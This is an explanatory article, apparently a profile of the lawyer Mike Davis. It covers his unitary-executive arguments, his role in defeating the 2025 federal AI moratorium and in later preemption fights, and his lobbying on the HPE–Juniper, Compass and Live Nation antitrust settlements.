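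Reuters had counted at least 470 targets of retribution under Trump by November 2025, in reporting that won a Pulitzer Prize, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of Reuters*. Trump had promised retribution himself and hardly needed Davis to persuade him, but Davis supplied legal arguments for it and made it sound normal to a large conservative audience.

### "All executive power"

The most important of those arguments concerns the president's control of the government. Article II of the Constitution begins by vesting "the executive Power" in a president, which Davis reads to mean all of it. In his view, Congress writes the laws, judges decide cases between the parties in front of them, and everything else belongs to the president, who answers to the voters. Lawyers call this the unitary executive theory, though Davis objects to the word "theory."

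Davis told Frontline that the president doesn't share executive power with multi-member boards, courts or Congress. On this view, every prosecutor and FBI agent works for the president, and an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) who doesn't report to the head of the agency is unconstitutional. He argues that unelected officials who can't be fired have become a fourth branch of government that makes, enforces and judges its own rules.

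The main objection is that Article I gives Congress the power to create and fund agencies, and Article II requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." On this view, the president has to carry out laws he dislikes, including those that give some officials a degree of independence. The Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), ruling that Congress could stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without a good reason. Congress has relied on the decision ever since when setting up independent agencies.

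The Court has been moving toward Davis's position. In 2020 it ruled that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single director of a consumer finance agency without cause. In May 2025 it let Trump keep two members of independent labor boards out of their jobs while they challenged their dismissals, but suggested the Federal Reserve was a special case. In December 2025 it heard the administration's request to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and most of the justices sounded sympathetic.

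Whatever happens to that precedent, the power to fire officials doesn't include the power to ignore Congress or the courts, and Davis's argument is weaker when he extends it that far. When the interviewer asked about the foreign aid agency USAID, Davis conceded that a president has to spend money as Congress directs, but then said the president could withhold it to prevent waste. If the president alone decides what counts as waste, Congress would have very little control over spending.

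He went further on the deportation flights. On March 15, 2025, James Boasberg, the chief federal trial judge in Washington, ordered the government to turn the planes around. Davis said that Trump had "a constitutional duty to ignore" the order, arguing that Boasberg had no jurisdiction and was interfering in a military operation. Three days after the interview, the Supreme Court gave Davis part of what he wanted, ruling 5–4 that the migrants should have sued in Texas, where the government was holding them. But all nine justices agreed that people in their position must get notice and a chance to challenge their removal. The usual rule is that the government obeys a court order until a higher court lifts it, even if the order is wrong, because otherwise the president would be the judge of his own case.

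Davis founded A3P partly to protect judges from impeachment, but six years later he wanted the House to open impeachment proceedings against Boasberg whether or not the votes were there. "I want the process to be the punishment," he said. He also suggested cutting $2 billion from the federal courts' budget of about $10 billion if Chief Justice John Roberts did not rein in the judges who kept blocking Trump. When the interviewer said this sounded like a threat, Davis agreed that it was.

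### Outside the administration

Trump said in October 2024 that he wanted Davis "in a very high capacity," and Trump's eldest son talked about making Davis attorney general, though an adviser later told Wren that this was trolling too. Davis thought he had little chance of being confirmed by the Senate, and he stayed outside the administration when Trump returned to office. The White House counsel's office handled judicial selection, and Stephen Kenny became its deputy responsible for nominations. Davis has no formal say in those choices, so his influence depends on whether people like Kenny and Trump listen to him.

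It is hard to know how often they do. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told Frontline that Davis was integral to setting up the new presidency. Davis wouldn't discuss his conversations with the administration, but said he gives no advice in private that he hasn't already given in public. He also said he was working with Grassley, who was again chairman of the Judiciary Committee, and other Republicans on legislation to restrain the courts.

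A3P now does a good deal of work unrelated to judges. In late October 2026 its website's front page still linked to a "Judicial Sabotage Tracker," but its newest articles called for Justice Department investigations of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and of Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan whom the group accused of threatening young people who wanted to work for Trump. That same month, Truthdig's *Meet the MAGA Lawyer Behind the Article III Project* (2026) reported that A3P's senior counsel, Will Chamberlain, thought countries should tolerate mild government corruption for the sake of political stability.

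The group's original work is about to get harder. Democrats won back the Senate in November, which will make it more difficult for Trump to appoint judges (Birle, 2026, *Trump's window for judicial nomination narrows after Democrats retake Senate*). On December 1, the White House urged Republican senators to "confirm all judges" still waiting before they lose control in January (McNeil, 2026, *Leave no nominee behind*). After that, a Democrat will run the Judiciary Committee and decide which nominees get a hearing.

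## How has he used his influence on AI law and merger cases?

Davis campaigns against the power of large technology companies through the Internet Accountability Project, which he founded in 2019. His opposition is probably partly personal. Twitter suspended him several times for "hateful conduct" before Elon Musk bought it in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *‘Good Riddance’* (2026). Davis blames Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, for creating unaccountable monopolies.

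In 2025 his campaign became a fight over preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage, or it can stop states from adding anything. Technology companies generally want the second kind, so that they don't have to follow 50 sets of rules. The 2025 AI moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for years while Congress worked out federal rules. Davis called this "AI amnesty" because nothing would have replaced the state laws in the meantime. The name exaggerates a little, since general laws, such as fraud laws, would still have applied to AI companies.

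### The AI moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium in 2024. House Republicans put a ten-year version into Trump's tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, admitted in June 2025 that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. The Senate's version would have denied states that regulated AI access to a $500 million fund.

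Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. Opponents replied that other industries already cope with different rules in different states, and that Congress had a poor record of passing technology laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was one of the moratorium's main critics. But over the last weekend of June she made a deal with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main backer in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state child-safety laws.

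That seemed to settle the matter. But according to Nguyen's July 2025 article in The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis phoned Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday, June 30, and asked for the first hour of his program, *War Room*. Bannon disliked the moratorium but had thought Blackburn's deal was good enough for Trump's supporters. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original and that they had to kill it. The two men and their guests then spent hours urging viewers to contact their senators. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts.

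Bannon also told Blackburn that his audience would back her if she dropped the deal. At about 6 p.m. he announced that she had, and she confirmed it two hours later. At 9 p.m. she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, filed an amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then joined them.

Davis was also lobbying the White House at the time. He told the AP (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025) that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. He told Nguyen that he had also lobbied "the key people" in the administration. (The Verge first called Davis a lawyer for Trump, then corrected the article because he doesn't personally represent the president.) Trump had reportedly approved the compromise, and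 lobbyists expected him to endorse it in the early hours of July 1, but he said nothing. At about 4 a.m. the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with even Cruz in favor of removing it.

### How much credit does Davis deserve?

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, said the two men's account was basically accurate. The lobbyists' view is stronger evidence than Van Beek's because at least some of them were on the losing side, while his organization was on the winning one.

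"Entirely" is still too strong. Before the vote, 37 state attorneys general and 17 governors wrote to Senate Republican leaders opposing the moratorium. The Heritage Foundation, children's safety groups and many Republican state lawmakers also opposed it, and AP reported that their campaign had been wearing down support for weeks. Davis's 9,000 contacts are his own figure, and even if all of them went to Republicans, they would average only about 170 for each of the party's 53 senators.

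The 99–1 result overstates his influence, because once the moratorium was certain to lose, senators had no reason to vote for it. The real margin was very thin. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed it, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as another Republican rebel. If all three were firm, Blackburn's switch was enough to defeat it.

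Who deserves credit depends largely on why Blackburn changed her mind. Transformer also reported that the deal fell apart after Bannon and others complained to her office. Her spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Blackburn had opposed the moratorium before the deal, so she may not have needed much persuading. But a politician's office would be unlikely to admit that a podcaster had changed her vote. Davis's most important contribution was probably his early phone call to Bannon, who said he wasn't planning to fight the compromise until Davis called. Trump's silence may have mattered as much, but only Davis has described the messages he says he sent.

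His reasons were that AI companies wanted to "steal every copyright in the world," harm children for profit and "cancel conservatives." The argument about children is the strongest, because states had passed protections that Congress hadn't. The copyright argument is weaker, because copyright is mostly federal law, which a ban on state AI laws wouldn't have affected. But some states do protect performers in other ways, as Tennessee did in 2024 with a law against unauthorized AI copies of a singer's voice.

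### From blocking preemption to bargaining over it

The White House and the technology industry tried again in late 2025 to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed. By then Davis was willing to accept a federal override on certain conditions. On Bannon's program, in an appearance summarized by South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*, he said that any such law has to protect the "four Cs" (children, conservatives, communities and creators) and that without those protections, "We'll stop it again." He was discussing these terms with Sacks and the rest of Trump's AI team. He agreed with the industry that some state laws were a problem, such as those that might require biased algorithms.

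On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone, so this one relies on lawsuits and federal funding. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* reported that the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also told the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflict with it and to set conditions on some federal broadband money. It called for a bill that would preempt state laws while protecting children and communities, preventing censorship and respecting copyright.

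Those are Davis's four Cs in slightly different words. Axios reported that populists close to Trump had offered the White House two drafts of their own that week and called their effort a failure, but the final order evidently reflected part of their argument. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the order put limits on the proposed legislation that were missing from a leaked earlier draft, including an instruction not to override state child-safety laws.

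Bannon was furious and told Axios that Sacks "completely misleads the President on preemption." Davis, by contrast, praised Sacks by name for working with Blackburn when she introduced a federal AI bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. He said the bill delivered "exactly what President Trump directed," apparently meaning the order. In the Article III Project's *A3P Statement on the Introduction of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, Davis listed measures against platforms that exploit children, regular audits for political bias, and a rule that companies must get creators' consent before training AI on their work, but he didn't name any measure for communities.

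Bannon had the better reading of the order. It directed government lawyers to challenge state laws right away but left the four Cs to a bill that Congress might never pass. That is close to what Davis had called amnesty. Davis probably reacted as he did because he saw more to gain by bargaining with Trump's team than by attacking it. He also rarely criticizes Trump.

In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a different plan. Their draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. That requirement gives the public something in exchange for preemption, but catastrophic risk isn't one of the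 four Cs.

The argument was still going on at the end of 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal preemption attempt since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argued on December 2 that Congress rather than the states should take charge, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

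### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) was paying Davis while he was fighting the technology industry over AI. HPE had agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations, behind Cisco, and the three together had more than 70 percent of the market. The Justice Department sued to block the deal on January 30, 2025. Davis posted on X, "Amen," and added, "3 into 2? You must sue."

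HPE then hired him to help save the deal. The fullest record of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), in which Judge P. Casey Pitts drew on emails and sworn testimony that a group of states had gathered. Pitts dated the hiring to January 2025 as well, so Davis would have had at most two days between applauding the lawsuit and working against it. HPE also hired William Levi, a former Justice Department chief of staff who had recommended people for top jobs there, and Arthur Schwartz, a Republican strategist.

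Gail Slater, the new head of the department's Antitrust Division, had been Davis's friend for at least eight years, and he had recommended her to Trump. On April 15 Davis met her and one of her deputies, Omeed Assefi, to discuss a settlement. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor and promised large investments in the United States. After a second meeting, at a private club in Washington on April 30, HPE's chief legal officer believed Assefi had agreed to settle.

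Slater's division rejected the offer. Her staff wanted HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business, because a software license would leave the merged company just as large. Slater also objected strongly to including investment promises unrelated to competition. At a meeting on June 5, she said she didn't want to deal with HPE's lobbyists any more. Her principal deputy, Roger Alford, told each person there, "No more lobbyists. I'm serious," as he shook their hand.

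HPE appealed to officials above her. On June 18 Levi and HPE's legal chief met Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, who handed the talks to Stanley Woodward, another senior official. They reached a settlement by June 27. HPE would license the software and sell Instant On, a business aimed mainly at smaller customers that had 0.1 percent of the market at issue in the lawsuit. Pitts wrote that the department's leaders had overridden the Antitrust Division's staff. Bloomberg credits Davis and Levi with the appeal to higher officials, but Pitts's account of the last weeks is mostly about Levi, HPE's own executives and Woodward. Schwartz had also lobbied the CIA, whose director supported the deal on national security grounds.

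### The alleged threat and the firings

The most serious allegation against Davis is that he threatened Slater in a phone call in May. Alford testified under oath that Slater was "extremely shooken up" and told him that Davis had said, "If you don't approve this settlement, I will destroy you." According to Alford, Davis also threatened to destroy her job. Alford didn't claim to have heard the call himself. Davis has denied making the call, according to The Washington Times (2026), which summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation. Pitts repeated Alford's testimony but didn't determine whether it was true.

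The department fired Alford and another deputy, Bill Rinner, in July 2025 for "insubordination." A few days earlier, Semafor's *Justice Department drama clouds White House’s antitrust approach* (2025) had reported that the two were on their way out, but a spokesman denied it. Alford says they were fired for objecting to the settlement. Davis admits he pushed for the firings, but says he did so because the two men had made "bogus" corruption allegations against him. Davis must mean earlier allegations, since Alford made his public accusations in August, after he was fired.

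Slater left on February 12, 2026, after a call from the White House personnel office. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Davis had recently criticized her to Trump in person and that this sped up her removal. Davis wouldn't comment on his role, though he posted "Good riddance." He probably helped push her out, but she had other problems. She and Woodward often clashed over his wish for quick settlements, and days before she left, Attorney General Pam Bondi had stopped her from replacing her own chief of staff.

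### Compass and Live Nation

Davis used the HPE settlement to attract other corporate clients, according to people who told Bloomberg about his pitch. They said he charged up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a month and offered to go above Slater to senior officials or the White House. Davis denied offering clients a way around her and called the story "fake news."

One client was Compass, which wanted to merge with Anywhere Real Estate. They were the country's two largest home-sales brokerages and had expected the antitrust review to last until late 2026. Bloomberg's sources said Davis persuaded senior officials to ignore a recommendation for an in-depth investigation. The deal closed on January 9. If the sources are right, this is a clearer example of his influence than the HPE case, where he was one of several advisers and the department had at least won some concessions.

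His part in the Live Nation case is harder to judge. The Justice Department had sued to break up the company, which owns Ticketmaster, but settled in March 2026 without making it sell any major business. Alford (2026), in his written testimony to Congress, *Corruption Takes Center Stage*, put the damages at four days of Live Nation's revenue. Davis was only one of the company's lobbyists, and Alford cited a report that Trump stepped in after hearing from a personal friend, the talent agent Ari Emanuel.

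A Justice Department spokesperson told the Journal that all the department's settlements "are based on the merits" and that consulting outsiders was normal. The department also accused the newspaper of relying on disgruntled former employees who had leaked confidential information. In April 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter asking the department's inspector general to investigate whether lobbyists had interfered in HPE, Compass and other cases. The letter relied largely on press reports and Alford's testimony, so it added more political pressure than new evidence.

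### The court's review

Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must decide whether this kind of antitrust settlement is in the public interest. On August 12, 2026, Pitts approved the HPE settlement. He found that HPE had failed to disclose Schwartz's lobbying and its contacts with national security officials, and that the government had failed to disclose other remedies it had considered. HPE had disclosed Davis's meetings. Pitts decided the omissions had done no lasting harm, because the states had since brought the facts out.

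He had "little doubt" that the merger might reduce competition. But the government could have lost at trial, since the merged company would have about 27 percent of the market and courts usually presume a merger illegal at 30 percent. The department could also have dropped the case and gotten nothing. He thought a weak settlement was better than either outcome.

HPE said it was gratified, according to Anderson's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval*. Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, claimed in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* that the court had approved the deal "under duress" after the administration threatened to drop the lawsuit. That overstates the ruling, because Pitts wrote about a risk that the government would drop the case and didn't mention a threat. But the approval doesn't clear Davis.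 Pitts wrote that the Tunney Act did not allow him to reject a settlement only because of how the parties had reached it, and that people alleging wrongdoing should pursue it through other legal or political action.

### Does the merger work fit his campaign?

In his replies to Bloomberg and the Journal, Davis disputed his critics' account of what he had done but didn't explain how the work fits with a campaign against corporate power. The best defense of him is that his campaign is mainly about companies that control what people can say and see online, while HPE sells networking equipment. HPE argued that it needed Juniper to compete with Cisco. There was also a reasonable case for settling, and Pitts noted that the department's own staff may have advised against suing.

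That defense doesn't fit Davis's January 2025 post. He wrote that the government must sue when a merger turns three competitors into two, and he didn't limit this to social media companies. He then took money to help such a merger go through. He hasn't said publicly why he changed his mind about HPE.

Alford blames Davis's side for his firing, so he isn't a neutral critic. He calls himself a conservative populist and complains that "the rule of law becomes the rule of lobbyists" when companies can win cases by hiring the president's friends. William Kovacic, a Republican former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar concern and asked whether antitrust analysis still "counts for anything."

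Live Nation is the hardest of Davis's clients to defend. In the fight over the AI moratorium, he had argued that states must be free to act against powerful companies when Washington won't. After the Justice Department settled with Live Nation, more than 30 state attorneys general from both parties rejected the deal, took the company to trial on their own, and won a unanimous jury verdict.
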